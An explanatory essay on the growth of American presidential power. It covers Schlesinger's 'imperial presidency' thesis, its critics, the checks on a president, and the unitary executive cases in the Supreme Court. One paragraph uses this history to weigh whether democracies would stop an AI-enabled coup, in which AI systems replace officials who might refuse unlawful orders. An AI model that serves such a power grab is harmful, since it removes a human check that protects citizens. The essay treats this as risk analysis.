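# The Imperial Presidency, Resilient Checks, and What They Imply for AI-Enabled Power

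## The presidency and the checks on it

In his 1973 book *The Imperial Presidency*, the historian Arthur M. Schlesinger Jr. argued that the American presidency had taken over powers the Constitution gives to Congress, first in war and then at home. Historians, lawyers and political scientists have debated ever since how well that description fits. Those who accept it note that the office has far more staff, money and armed force than it had a century ago. Others, including the law professor Jack Goldsmith, respond that people and institutions can still stop a president and have done so.

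### What the president holds and what Congress keeps

Unlike a prime minister, an American president serves a fixed four-year term that Congress cannot end early over bad policy. Article II of the Constitution, as reproduced in the National Archives' *The Constitution of the United States*, is short. It gives the president "the executive Power" and command of the army and navy, and requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The president can also pardon federal crimes, make treaties if two thirds of the senators present agree, and appoint judges and senior officials with the Senate's consent. Under Article I, the president can veto a bill by sending it back to Congress, and it then becomes law only if two thirds of both the House of Representatives and the Senate pass it again.

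Congress has the longer and more specific list of powers. It makes the laws, levies taxes, borrows money, regulates foreign trade, declares war, and raises and governs the armed forces. Nobody may draw money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it by law, and an appropriation for the army can last no more than two years. Only the House can impeach a president or another official, which means bringing formal charges, and only the Senate can try the case. A convicted official loses the post and can be barred from future office. Criminal prosecution may follow, although since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Trump v. United States* a former president has at least presumptive immunity for official acts.

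The Constitution does not define "executive Power", and much of the later dispute is about what the term means. The Heritage Foundation's *The Executive Vesting Clause*, an essay from a conservative research institute, reads it broadly, as traditionally covering foreign affairs and the appointment, direction and removal of officials as well as carrying out the law. Even on that reading, other clauses limit the grant. Declaring war, for example, is an executive power that the framers gave to Congress. The branches also share functions, which blurs the boundaries between them: presidents can veto bills, senators vote on executive appointments, and congressional committees investigate how officials apply the law. When a president sends forces into a fight that Congress has not authorised, both the president and Congress can cite a clause in their support.

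### What each check needs

A check is any person or institution that can stop, reverse or punish a president's act. Each check depends on conditions that may be missing when it is needed.

Federal judges decide only "Cases" and "Controversies", so they cannot rule on an unlawful order until someone sues over it. That person must have standing, the legal right to bring the case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Participation in Litigation*, the plaintiff must show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant's unlawful conduct caused and that a favourable ruling would repair. A laboratory whose grant the president has cancelled easily meets this test, but a citizen who merely believes that the president broke the law does not. A person who suspects secret surveillance but cannot prove it often fails the test too.

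Members of Congress who sue to defend its powers usually fail as well, though they have the most obvious interest in doing so. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members challenged a law that let the president cancel individual items of spending. The Supreme Court rejected their suit, holding, according to FindLaw's summary, that they had to allege a personal injury. *Trump May Have the Veto, but Congress May Have the Courts*, an opinion piece by Moukawsher, a retired Connecticut judge, argues that Congress would have a stronger case if it sued as a body, and that no president could veto its decision to sue. That may be right, but it is far from settled. The justices in *Raines* also remarked that nobody had sued over lost official power in earlier confrontations between the president and one or both chambers, which does little to help a chamber that wants to be the first.

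Courts also depend on others to obey them. Judges serve for life in practice and Congress cannot cut their pay, so they are free to rule against the president who chose them. Lotz (2026), in *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation*, reported one such case that September. But the marshals who enforce judges' orders work for the Justice Department, and a president can pardon criminal contempt. Pompilio (2026), in *1,444 Cases*, found that number of immigration cases in which judges had documented the government ignoring their orders. That is far too many to attribute to mistakes by a few employees, but the count includes only violations that a judge recorded and is not given as a share of all orders, so it doesn't show how often the government complies.

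Judges have grown warier of what government lawyers tell them. Courts normally apply a "presumption of regularity", assuming that officials act properly and for the reasons they give. Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley (2026), in *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)*, catalogue the conduct since January 2025 that has led judges to withhold it. Open defiance of the Supreme Court would be more serious, and Brookings' *Is the growth of executive power a threat to constitutional democracy?* (2025) warns that a president could get away with it if a majority of the public came to see the courts as illegitimate.

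Congress needs votes, and how many depends on what it is trying to do.

| What Congress wants to do | Votes it needs | Can the president veto it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new money or a new law | A majority in either chamber | No |
| Reject a nominee | A majority of the Senate | No |
| Block a treaty | More than one third of senators present | No |
| Impeach | A majority of the House | No |
| Convict and remove | Two thirds of senators present | No |
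| Repeal a power, end an emergency or stop a war by law | A majority in both chambers, then two thirds of both after a veto | Yes |

Congress can therefore withhold something the president still needs fairly easily, but it is hard to take back something the president already has, because 34 of the 100 senators are enough to sustain a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* counted 2,576 vetoes from 1789 to the summer of 2019, of which Congress had overridden 111, or 4.3 per cent. By December 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. presidents*, there had been 2,596 vetoes and 112 overrides. The rate slightly understates Congress's success, since the total includes pocket vetoes, which kill a bill after Congress has adjourned and which it has no chance to override. The 34-senator threshold matters most when a president vetoes a limit on himself, as Donald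 Trump did with his first two vetoes, in 2019. One preserved a national emergency he had declared, and the other preserved American involvement in the war in Yemen.

Several laws of the 1970s let Congress halt a president's action by a simple majority vote in both chambers, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down that kind of provision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), and Congress rewrote the laws to require a resolution that the president can veto. As the Niskanen Center's *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* explains, stopping an unwilling president now takes two thirds of both chambers instead of a simple majority. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is the clearest case. By February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), members had submitted 16 resolutions to end an emergency,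 and only one had become law. President Biden signed that resolution, which ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, so no emergency had ended this way against a president's will.

Measures to check the president often fall well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. In July 2026 the House adopted a measure rebuking Trump over the war in Iran, but the Senate rejected a separate one soon afterwards, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*. In September the Senate rejected another by 49 to 50, with four Republicans in favour, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*. The separation of powers relies, according to Brookings, on members of each branch being motivated to defend that branch's powers. Party loyalty now gives many of them a reason not to.

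In January 2026, the House failed to override Trump's vetoes of two bills, one for a Colorado water pipeline and one for a Florida flood-control project. Congress had passed both without objection a month earlier, according to E&E News' *House fails to override Trump vetoes*. Axios' *House Republicans vote to sustain Trump vetoes* (2026) reports override votes of 248 to 177 and 236 to 188, which were 36 and 47 votes short of the required two-thirds. The small stakes make the result hard to interpret. Dozens of Republicans would not oppose the president even on local water projects, but perhaps they gave way because the projects were minor.

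To check a president, voters need elections and information. The whole House and a third of the Senate face voters every two years. A second-term president never faces them again, so voters can punish only the president's party. They did so in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats. From January 2027, those majorities are enough to refuse money, reject nominees, run investigations and impeach. They are too small to convict or override a veto. At full attendance, both take 67 senators, and an override also takes 290 representatives. Elections are also an imprecise check. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributed the result to frustration with Trump, but nobody can say how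 much of that frustration concerned the reach of presidential power.

Information comes largely from the press, which can expose an abuse but cannot end one. For anything secret, reporters rely mostly on officials as sources.

Officials are the check that can act earliest. A president relies on soldiers, prosecutors, tax inspectors and clerks to carry out almost every order, and if enough of them refuse, it isn't carried out. To refuse, they must know what the order is for, have grounds to think it wrong, and either have some protection from dismissal or be ready to lose their jobs. The president must also have trouble finding willing replacements, or the refusal will only delay the order. Apart from impeachment, the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officials, so lawyers fight hard over the president's power to dismiss executive officials, known as the removal power. Under the unitary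 executive theory, all federal executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. The further courts take that theory, the fewer officials can refuse an order and keep their jobs. This would weaken the other checks too, since plaintiffs' evidence and committees' questions often start with information from an official.

### Two readings of the same history

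One way to read American history is to follow the level of presidential power over decades. In Brookings's version, Congress reasserted itself after the Civil War and again after the First World War, and weaker presidencies followed. Presidential power did not fall back in the same way after Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman, because the agencies of the 1930s and the large standing military of the Cold War stayed. Congress has since expanded that power further, and more than 120 grants of emergency power are now on the books. People who read history this way are alarmed by how much more a president can do alone today than a century ago.

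The other reading is about how individual flagrant abuses ended. Richard Nixon, for example, resigned when he faced impeachment. If most such cases ended in exposure, defeat or punishment, then the checks worked, whatever happened to the overall level of presidential power in the meantime.

Both can be true at once. Suppose a president declares an emergency and uses an old statute to freeze a newspaper's bank accounts. The newspaper sues, a judge orders the bank to release the money, and the official who signed the freeze resigns. This is a reversal, meaning that a particular abuse is ended or punished. But the statute is still there, and the next president can try again with a better-drafted order. A retrenchment, meaning a lasting cut in the power that made the abuse possible, would come only if Congress narrowed the statute or the Supreme Court ruled that no president may use it in this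 way. If this happened ten times without a retrenchment, one historian might count ten successes for the checks, while another might note that presidents still had the same power.

The two historians disagree about what the eleventh president learned from the ten reversals. The power is smaller in practice than it looks in statute if that president learned to expect defeat, but not if the only lesson was to draft more carefully. The list of known abuses is also biased in favor of the checks, since it leaves out any abuse that nobody exposed.

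People who assess the risks of advanced AI argue over this history because they use it as evidence on whether an established democracy would stop someone who was using AI to take power, which nobody can test directly. Much depends on whether the attempt is sudden or slow. A sudden seizure is an open, rapid and usually unlawful taking of power, such as a coup. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group would use AI systems for work that once needed many willing people, so officials who refused to cooperate would be less of a threat to it. A slow accretion is a growth of power through many small steps, each lawful or arguable, none of which provokes a decisive response. Goldsmith's side of the argument is most reassuring about sudden seizures, where there is a flagrant act to expose and reverse. Slow accretion may never involve such an act, and it is where Schlesinger's side gives the most cause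 for worry.

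## Schlesinger's argument in The Imperial Presidency

Before writing *The Imperial Presidency*, Schlesinger had spent most of his career supporting strong presidents. He had written admiring histories of Andrew Jackson, Franklin Roosevelt and John F. Kennedy, and had worked for Kennedy in the White House. Many scholars of his generation shared his view. Fisher, in *The Law*, describes half a century of historians and political scientists who credited presidents with almost magical expertise and good intentions, and who gave little thought to legal limits. When Harry Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking Congress, Schlesinger defended his authority to do so. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin called Schlesinger one of the "high-flying prerogative men" for this defense.

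Vietnam and Watergate changed Schlesinger's mind. The historian Andrew Preston recounts in *The Emperor Is Dead—Long Live the Empire* that Schlesinger was supposed to be writing a biography of Robert F. Kennedy in early 1973 but could not get going. In March he started a pamphlet on presidential power instead. By August he had written 200,000 words, and the book came out in November, nine months before Richard Nixon resigned. The phrase "imperial presidency" predated the book. The newspaper columnist Tom Wicker had been applying it to Nixon's White House since January 1972, and Senator J. William Fulbright used it later that year.

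### Why the power stopped going back

The book begins with war, which only Congress has the right to start. Presidents soon tested that limit. In 1846 James K. Polk sent troops into land that both Mexico and the United States claimed, and asked Congress to recognise a war once the fighting had begun. Abraham Lincoln went much further in the Civil War, when he enlarged the army, censored newspapers and suspended habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge review the detention, all without authority from Congress. But according to SourceWatch's *The Imperial Presidency*, a summary of the book with page references, Schlesinger gave weight to the fact that Lincoln did not pretend the Constitution allowed these acts. Lincoln defended them as necessary to save the country and said that the powers would end with the emergency.

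After the Civil War, the presidency lost much of the power it had gained. In 1866 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution binds the government in war as well as in peace. The House impeached Lincoln's successor, Andrew Johnson, and although the Senate acquitted him, the office was weak for a generation. In 1885 Woodrow Wilson, then a young political scientist, described the system as "congressional government". The president gained power again in the war with Spain and in the First World War, and Congress again took much of it back. Even Franklin Roosevelt could not stop Congress from passing strict neutrality laws in the 1930s. In an essay for The New Republic written some 13 years after Nixon's fall, Schlesinger recalled Roosevelt's reply to the French prime minister's plea for help in June 1940. Roosevelt promised supplies but added that only Congress could make military commitments.

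Schlesinger explains the change after 1945 by arguing that the emergency never ended. The Cold War followed the Second World War almost at once, and Americans came to believe that they were in permanent danger. Truman persuaded a reluctant Congress to fund a modest aid programme for Greece and Turkey by presenting it as part of a worldwide struggle. By 1952 he had 3.6 million people in the armed forces, dozens of new treaty obligations, and a Central Intelligence Agency that would soon help overthrow the governments of Iran and Guatemala. The size of the peacetime military mattered a great deal, because a president who already commands a large army does not need to ask Congress for one before starting a war. In the late nineteenth century the British observer James Bryce had found a tyrannical president "hard to imagine", partly because a president had no standing army and could not create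 one. *Reassessing the “Imperial Presidency”* (Koenig, 1981) uses that quotation against Schlesinger, but it also shows how much had changed.

Congress could still have objected but mostly chose not to. Schlesinger called the change "as much a matter of congressional abdication as of presidential usurpation" in his foreword, which *An Imperial Presidency’s ‘Prerogative’* (Doughty, 2026) quotes at length. He gave two reasons why legislators would hand over their own power. First, members of Congress trust their own information and judgment on domestic questions but lack that confidence on foreign ones, so they defer to the president. Second, many members preferred to know little, because then nobody could hold them responsible, and much of what shocked them in leaked documents had already appeared in print. In 1964 Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf resolution, which let Lyndon Johnson use force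 in Southeast Asia as he saw fit. After Congress repealed it, Nixon continued the war, citing his position as commander in chief.

Secrecy made it easier for Congress to acquiesce. Presidents could classify documents in the name of national security, or withhold them from Congress under "executive privilege", and in both cases the executive judged its own claim. Officials classified reports on bows and arrows, shark repellent and monkeys in space. They used the same system to hide American bombing in Laos and Cambodia, and members of Congress could not vote to end bombing they did not know about. Schlesinger thought that officials who could withhold information would soon leak it selectively and then lie about it.

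In the last step, presidents applied to domestic affairs the powers they had claimed in foreign affairs. Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated, a practice known as impoundment. Earlier presidents had done this too, but Nixon did it to abolish whole programmes that Congress wanted to keep. He treated executive privilege as a right that no court or committee could review. He cited national security to authorise wiretaps and burglaries, and to set up the "plumbers", a private White House unit that carried out its own break-ins. Schlesinger saw Nixon as moving towards a "plebiscitary" presidency, in which the president answers to the voters every four years and, short of impeachment, to nobody in between. He therefore concluded, in the book's best-known judgment, that Nixon's presidency was "not an aberration but a culmination".

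That judgment fits some of Nixon's conduct better than the rest. In *Dealing With an Out-of-Control President (1973)*, an essay for *The Atlantic* that shares its closing pages with the book, Schlesinger wrote that a president could more or less plausibly claim that impoundment and the secret air war over Cambodia fell within his discretion. But he called the long list of potential criminal charges "unique in the history of the presidency" and blamed Nixon personally for the moral atmosphere in which his aides had acted. If he was right, two centuries of precedent did not produce the burglaries. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books made this complaint in December 1973, writing that Schlesinger's history "prepares us for Nixon but does not explain him". The complaint is fair, although the reviewer's own explanation, a ruthless culture that ran through American business and politics,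 is vaguer than anything in the book. Schlesinger can more easily defend the narrower claim that the accumulated powers gave Nixon the means and a ready excuse, and that his character determined what he did with them.

Presidents did not always succeed in extending their war powers to domestic affairs. In 1952, in a case Schlesinger also recounts, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he feared would hurt the war effort in Korea. The Supreme Court ruled against him, and the majority refused to extend his authority as commander in chief to domestic industry. The case suggests that courts were more willing to resist a president at home than abroad, as Schlesinger's account of Congress's lack of confidence would predict.

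### Primacy without supremacy

According to Preston, Schlesinger accepted "presidential primacy" in foreign policy but rejected "presidential supremacy". A president with primacy takes the initiative and negotiates, but then has to persuade people who can refuse. Claiming supremacy means deciding alone and treating powers that the Constitution divides as belonging to one branch. Schlesinger held that the branches of government should share all great decisions. Congress would therefore also have to be stopped if it tried to make a shared power exclusively its own.

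The rule is hard to apply in advance, because it allows exceptions and depends heavily on the character of the president. Schlesinger accepted that Kennedy had needed to act alone and in secret during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but thought later presidents were wrong to treat a unique emergency as a precedent. However, a president who wants to act alone will usually believe that the emergency is unique. Preston points out that Roosevelt and Kennedy, two of Schlesinger's heroes, did as much as anyone to concentrate war powers in the White House, and that Schlesinger still admired them because he thought they had used those powers responsibly. The historian Laura Kalman likewise observes that Schlesinger's preferences among presidents influence his judgment of what they did.

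Schlesinger's fear of overcorrection shaped his views on remedies. He opposed replacing the president with a committee of six, as the historian Barbara Tuchman had proposed, because nobody would know whom to impeach. He opposed a single six-year term because a president who could never seek re-election would have less reason to listen to the public. He admired Senator Sam Ervin, who led the Senate's Watergate investigation, but thought Ervin's bills would make the president subordinate to Congress. One bill would have let congressional committees decide whether claims of executive privilege were valid. Schlesinger asked whether its supporters would have wanted Joseph McCarthy to have that power, since McCarthy's committee had hounded officials as suspected communists twenty years earlier.

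He had similar doubts about the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over Nixon's veto in the month the book appeared. It requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Unless Congress authorises the operation, the president must withdraw them after 60 days, with up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal. While Congress was drafting it, Schlesinger criticised its restraints as unsound and possibly counterproductive, whereas Wicker thought they did not go nearly far enough. Schlesinger preferred a scheme without a deadline, in which the president would have to report at once, give Congress all the information and the justification, and keep reporting. Congress could end the fighting at any time by a joint vote. After the *Chadha* ruling of 1983, a president could have vetoed such a vote, so Congress would have needed the same two-thirds majority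 to override him. By the time of the New Republic essay, Schlesinger had concluded that the Resolution had not restrained presidents at all.

Schlesinger expected politics to restrain presidents more effectively than law. Congress could tie a president down with "a thousand small legal strings", he wrote, but like Gulliver the president could always break loose. Congress, the press and the public could bring down any president by withdrawing their consent, with impeachment as the last resort. He therefore wanted Americans to show less reverence for the office and Nixon's circle to be punished as a warning to later presidents and their staff.

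Schlesinger expected "many, many years" to pass before another White House staff took such liberties with the law as Nixon's had. He noticed that corruption seemed to occur in the White House about every fifty years, and advised Americans to be on the alert "around the year 2023". Doughty, writing during Donald Trump's second term, calls this an astounding prediction. The coincidence is striking, but Schlesinger was extrapolating from very few scandals. His forecast is also hard to reconcile with what he wrote later. Only a dozen years after Nixon resigned, it emerged that Ronald Reagan's National Security Council staff had secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Schlesinger described that affair as a return of the imperial presidency.

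A president indifferent to public disapproval is an even greater problem for Schlesinger's argument. The Liberal Currents essay *Reconstructing the Executive Branch*, written early in the second year of Trump's second term, takes up Schlesinger's remark that a president used to carry some checks and balances "within his own breast". The essay lists impounded funds, unlawful dismissals and a war against Iran without a declaration from Congress, and asks what can stop a president who feels bound by neither norms nor law. Schlesinger's answer in 1973 was impeachment, but the Senate has never convicted a president.

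### A theory of growth or of cycles?

Events soon made the book's title look dated. In 1980 Gerald Ford, who had succeeded Nixon and lost the next election, said the country had "not an imperial presidency, but an imperiled presidency". Koenig, a political scientist, criticized the book's argument a year later. He read Schlesinger as describing a steady rise in presidential power, and replied that this power rises and falls with wars, public moods and the incumbent's skills. He also thought Schlesinger had badly underrated Congress. It had pushed reluctant presidents into war in 1812 and 1898. Within a year of the New Deal's first hundred days, the Senate had rejected a treaty Roosevelt wanted and both chambers had overridden one of his vetoes. Congress had also funded the Vietnam War every year and could have ended it by refusing.

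Some of this criticism does not apply to Schlesinger's argument. He described presidential power receding after each war before 1941, so his account was not simply linear, and a Congress that kept paying for a war it disliked is close to what he meant by abdication. Koenig's evidence on Nixon is a stronger objection. Congress rejected Nixon's proposals more often than those of any other modern president, and it cut off funds for the fighting in Cambodia. As Koenig put it, a claim of imperial power "does not necessarily constitute actual power". Schlesinger's book is largely about what presidents claimed, so readers can easily overlook how often those presidents failed to get their way.

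Schlesinger kept revising his verdict as presidents changed. In the New Republic essay, he dismissed Congress's recovery of power after Watergate as "largely make-believe". In the 1989 epilogue to the book, he held that Reagan had revived some of Nixon's national-security excesses but not all of them. In 1998, with a special prosecutor pursuing Bill Clinton, he agreed that the imperial presidency was dormant. After the Senate acquitted Clinton the following year, Schlesinger worried in *How History Will Judge Him* that the office had become too weak. He now thought some of the post-Watergate reforms were too strong and urged Congress to abolish two of their products, the independent counsel who had investigated Clinton and the inspectors general, who look for wrongdoing inside federal agencies.

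Other observers also had trouble telling whether the imperial presidency had ended. A Cato Institute study argued that it had returned in Clinton's foreign policy, at about the time Schlesinger thought it was dormant. The historian Michael Beschloss announced its end in late 2000. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Return of the Imperial Presidency?* records that after George W. Bush addressed Congress in September 2001, Beschloss declared on television that "the imperial presidency is back". In a new introduction to the book's 2004 edition, Schlesinger wrote that Bush's war on terror had put an "unprecedented, and at times unbearable, strain" on the Constitution.

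These verdicts, read in order, look more like a theory of cycles than one of steady growth. By Schlesinger's account, Reagan did not go as far as Nixon, and the presidency was in retreat before and after Reagan. Unlike Koenig, Schlesinger thought the cycle favored the presidency. In 1973 he wrote that power was "bound to flow back to the presidency", because a complicated society needs a government and Congress cannot run one. He later added that the Cold War had made the imperial presidency partly permanent. On this view, even a weak president like Ford holds an office with a large army, an intelligence service and broad legal powers, which the next president can use again.

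This position is coherent but hard to test. A quiet presidency counts as a pause and an assertive one as a return, so almost any sequence of presidents would fit. Schlesinger never offered a measure of whether presidents kept more power after each retreat than after the previous one, which he would have needed to show long-run growth.

### Other explanations for the same growth

Preston accepts that presidents have come to dominate decisions about war, but he disputes the cause. Schlesinger argued that presidents had usurped powers that belonged to Congress, and that Congress could in principle take them back. Preston thinks the United States became a kind of empire, with military commitments around the world and an almost limitless idea of what threatens it, and that such a country will have an imperial presidency regardless of the Constitution. He thinks Schlesinger's "strong Presidency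 within the Constitution" exists only because Americans have stretched the Constitution to fit it. A 1973 essay in The New York Review of Books had already warned that laws on war powers would probably fail until someone tackled the underlying militarism.

Schlesinger was closer to this view than Preston's criticism implies. He wrote in the book that "messianic globalism" was proving too much for the Constitution, and in the New Republic essay he traced the imperial temptation directly to it. But he thought Americans had chosen this policy and could give it up, whereas Preston thinks a superpower may have no such choice. The 1990s are the closest thing to a test. The Soviet threat disappeared, but most of the bases and alliances stayed, and in 1999 Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without authorisation from Congress. That favours Preston, at least on war. His account explains less about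 presidents' power at home, over prosecutors, spending and the civil service, and several later writers have tried to extend Schlesinger's thesis to these areas.

The political scientist Andrew Rudalevige, in *The New Imperial Presidency* (2005), examined what happened to the reforms of the 1970s. Congress had written procedures for controlling war, spending and secrecy, but they worked only if later members were willing to use them, and those members usually let presidents ignore them. In Rudalevige's account, presidential power can therefore grow through years in which Congress does not enforce its own laws, without any bold seizure by a president.

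Two law professors focused on the executive branch. Peter Shane argued in *Madison's Nightmare* (2009) that a legal doctrine had changed how officials behave. Government lawyers who believe the Constitution gives the president sweeping authority come to treat Congress's questions as intrusions and stop consulting people who might disagree. Bruce Ackerman, in *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* (2010), worried more about institutions. Primaries can select extreme candidates, who bring many loyalist staff into the White House. Lawyers there and in the Justice Department then quickly write opinions declaring the president's plans lawful, long before any judge sees them. Ackerman's explanation is the most specific of the three, and the process he describes would work in peacetime and under a president with no interest in foreign wars. He proposed a tribunal inside the executive branch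 to rule early on whether such plans are lawful.

William Howell and Terry Moe, two political scientists, changed their minds much as Schlesinger had. In *Relic* (2016) they argued that Congress was too parochial to solve national problems and that presidents needed more power over legislation. In *Trajectory of Power* (2025) they explained the rise of a "strongman presidency". Their explanation begins with the growth of the administrative state, the federal agencies that regulate business, pollution, welfare and much else. Presidents of both parties wanted to control those agencies, but Republicans increasingly wanted to shrink them and could not get Congress to repeal the laws behind them. A president who could command every agency and dismiss anyone who resisted might do much of the shrinking without Congress. The unitary executive theory supplied the constitutional argument for giving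 presidents that power.

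## The unitary executive, from theory to Supreme Court doctrine

The unitary executive theory rests on the opening words of Article II, which vest "the executive Power" in "a President of the United States of America". Its defenders stress that there is only one president. Most states in 1787 had a governor who could act only with a council's consent, and the framers chose not to copy that arrangement. One person cannot collect taxes, prosecute fraud and deliver the mail alone, so Congress creates offices to do this work. According to the theory, the officials who fill them have no executive power of their own, so a law that protects a commissioner from dismissal gives part of the president's power to someone else.

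The best argument for this arrangement is accountability. Regulators are unelected, and the president and vice-president, who run together, are the only officials the whole country votes for. Voters who dislike what a regulator has done can blame the president, but that is fair only if the president could have stopped it. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that an executive of several people would hide its mistakes, because each member could blame the others. James Madison told the first Congress that a "chain of dependence" should run from the lowest officials to the president, and from the president to the public. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on both men in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court decision that turned much of the theory into law.

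The argument is more convincing for some jobs than for others. If a president campaigned on looser rules for banks, it seems right that bank regulators should loosen them. But some officials decide whether a company broke the law, or whether a manager had good grounds to sack a civil servant. If the president can dismiss them for a ruling he dislikes, they have a reason to favour his friends, and voters may never find out.

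### How much power, and who controls it

How much power the executive branch has is a separate question from how completely the president controls it, though people often confuse the two. If Congress lets an agency ban dangerous toys, the executive branch gains a power, whoever runs the agency. Whether the president can dismiss the agency's head for banning a donor's toy is a question about control. Someone can consistently want a small executive branch that obeys the president in everything, or a large one in which many officials are independent.

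*The Unitary Executive* (2008), by law professors Steven Calabresi and Christopher Yoo, is mainly about presidents' control over the executive branch. It covers every presidency from George Washington's to George W. Bush's and argues that presidents consistently defended their authority to dismiss officials, direct their work and overrule their decisions. This history matters to the argument because courts may treat long toleration of a practice as evidence that it is lawful. Usually Congress has tolerated what presidents did, but here the question is whether presidents had come to accept limits that Congress put on them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent in *Slaughter*, thinks they had. More than a dozen presidents went along with agencies whose heads they could not freely dismiss, and none vetoed a law creating one. Presidents sign laws for many reasons, but this record still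 counts against the claim that they consistently resisted such limits.

Saikrishna Prakash, another law professor, also thinks the Constitution gives the president control of the executive branch. Yet in *The Living Presidency* (2020) he attacks the growth of presidential power almost as fiercely as Schlesinger did. Prakash rejects the idea that practice can change what the Constitution means. A president oversteps, Congress does nothing, and government lawyers cite the episode as a precedent for the next president, who goes further. Since presidents can act faster than Congress or the courts, they gain the most from any rule that lets repeated violations become law. Prakash would have Congress decide on war, as the text provides, and would leave the president with full control of the executive branch but much less power overall.

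John Yoo, who is no relation of Christopher Yoo, defends broad presidential power as well as tight presidential control of the executive branch. He worked in the Justice Department after the attacks of September 2001 and wrote some of its most disputed legal opinions, including on the interrogation of prisoners. His book *Crisis and Command* (2010) argues that the Constitution lets presidential power expand in an emergency, and that the presidents whom historians rank highest, such as Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, used it that way. Congress can respond by refusing funds or impeaching the president. Schlesinger had instead praised Lincoln for admitting that he was acting outside the law. If John Yoo is right, less of what Lincoln did was illegal, and a later president who used emergency power would not have to admit to breaking the law.

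Someone can therefore believe in the unitary executive without supporting the imperial presidency. The removal cases are about the president's control over officials. How far they also increased the president's power depends on what those officials were already allowed to do.

### A postmaster and a trade commissioner

The Constitution does not say who can dismiss executive officers, and the first Congress had to address the question in 1789 when it created the departments of foreign affairs, war and the treasury. Some members thought the Senate had to agree to a dismissal because it had agreed to the appointment. Madison and his allies thought the power was the president's alone. They got the House to drop a clause saying that the president could remove the secretary of foreign affairs, since it might look as if Congress was granting the power. They replaced it with one about who would look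 after the department's papers once the president had removed the secretary. Lawyers call this the Decision of 1789, and they still disagree about what it established.

The Supreme Court took up the question in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Woodrow Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, held that the law was unconstitutional, with three justices dissenting. The law did not limit the president's reasons for dismissing anyone, so Taft could have ruled only that Congress may not give itself a say in dismissals. Instead he wrote at length about the president's need to remove anyone for whom he could no longer be responsible, and the breadth of that language has been a problem ever since.

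*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) concerned a limit on the president's power to remove officials. Congress had created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to stop unfair business practices, and had allowed presidents to remove its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin Roosevelt wanted William Humphrey gone, a conservative member who had called the commission "an instrument of oppression", and dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, his executor sued for the unpaid salary, and the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the commission's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's ("quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial"), and that the commission exercised no executive power.

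That reasoning was never very good, because the commission investigated companies and brought cases against them, which most people would call enforcing the law. Justice Robert Jackson complained in 1952 that judges were using the word "quasi" like a bedspread pulled over an unmade bed. But the result was useful to Congress, which created many more agencies like the commission, usually with several members, fixed terms, seats for both parties and protection from dismissal without cause. *Humphrey's Executor* gave Humphrey's heirs their money and, for most of a century, limited presidents' power to dismiss the members of such agencies.

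### How a lone dissent gained a majority

In the 1980s the theory was popular among lawyers in Ronald Reagan's Justice Department, but it had little support on the Supreme Court. *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned the independent counsel, a prosecutor whom judges appointed to investigate senior officials. Congress had created the post after Watergate so that presidents could not sack the person investigating them, and the attorney general could dismiss the counsel only for good cause. The Court upheld the arrangement by seven votes to one. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, a conservative, asked whether the protection stopped the president from doing his constitutional job, and decided that it did not. He also conceded that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, "at least to some degree". That concession damaged the main precedent for protecting officials from dismissal, even though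 the ruling itself strengthened the protection.

Antonin Scalia dissented alone. He argued that prosecuting crime is an executive function and that the Constitution gives the president all of the executive power, so no prosecutor can be independent of the president. He also warned about giving a prosecutor one target and almost no limit on time or money. This second argument prevailed before the first, when Congress let the independent counsel law expire in 1999 after the long investigation of Bill Clinton had turned members of both parties against it.

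The legal argument took longer to succeed and depended on appointments to the Supreme Court. George W. Bush appointed Roberts and Samuel Alito, who had both been lawyers in the Reagan administration. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), Roberts wrote for a five-to-four majority that Congress could not protect members of an accounting board from dismissal when the commissioners who could dismiss them were also protected. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), again by five to four, he held that Congress could not protect an agency's sole director from dismissal by the president. The president's power to remove officials was now the general rule, though Roberts recognised exceptions for certain expert commissions with several members and for some junior officers with narrow duties.

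In a passage of *Seila Law* that Alito and Brett Kavanaugh joined, Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a commission. Six years later, all three voted to strike down the protection that made such a commission independent. Sotomayor understandably emphasized this in her dissent, since a Congress that had followed the suggestion would have created another agency that the president could control.

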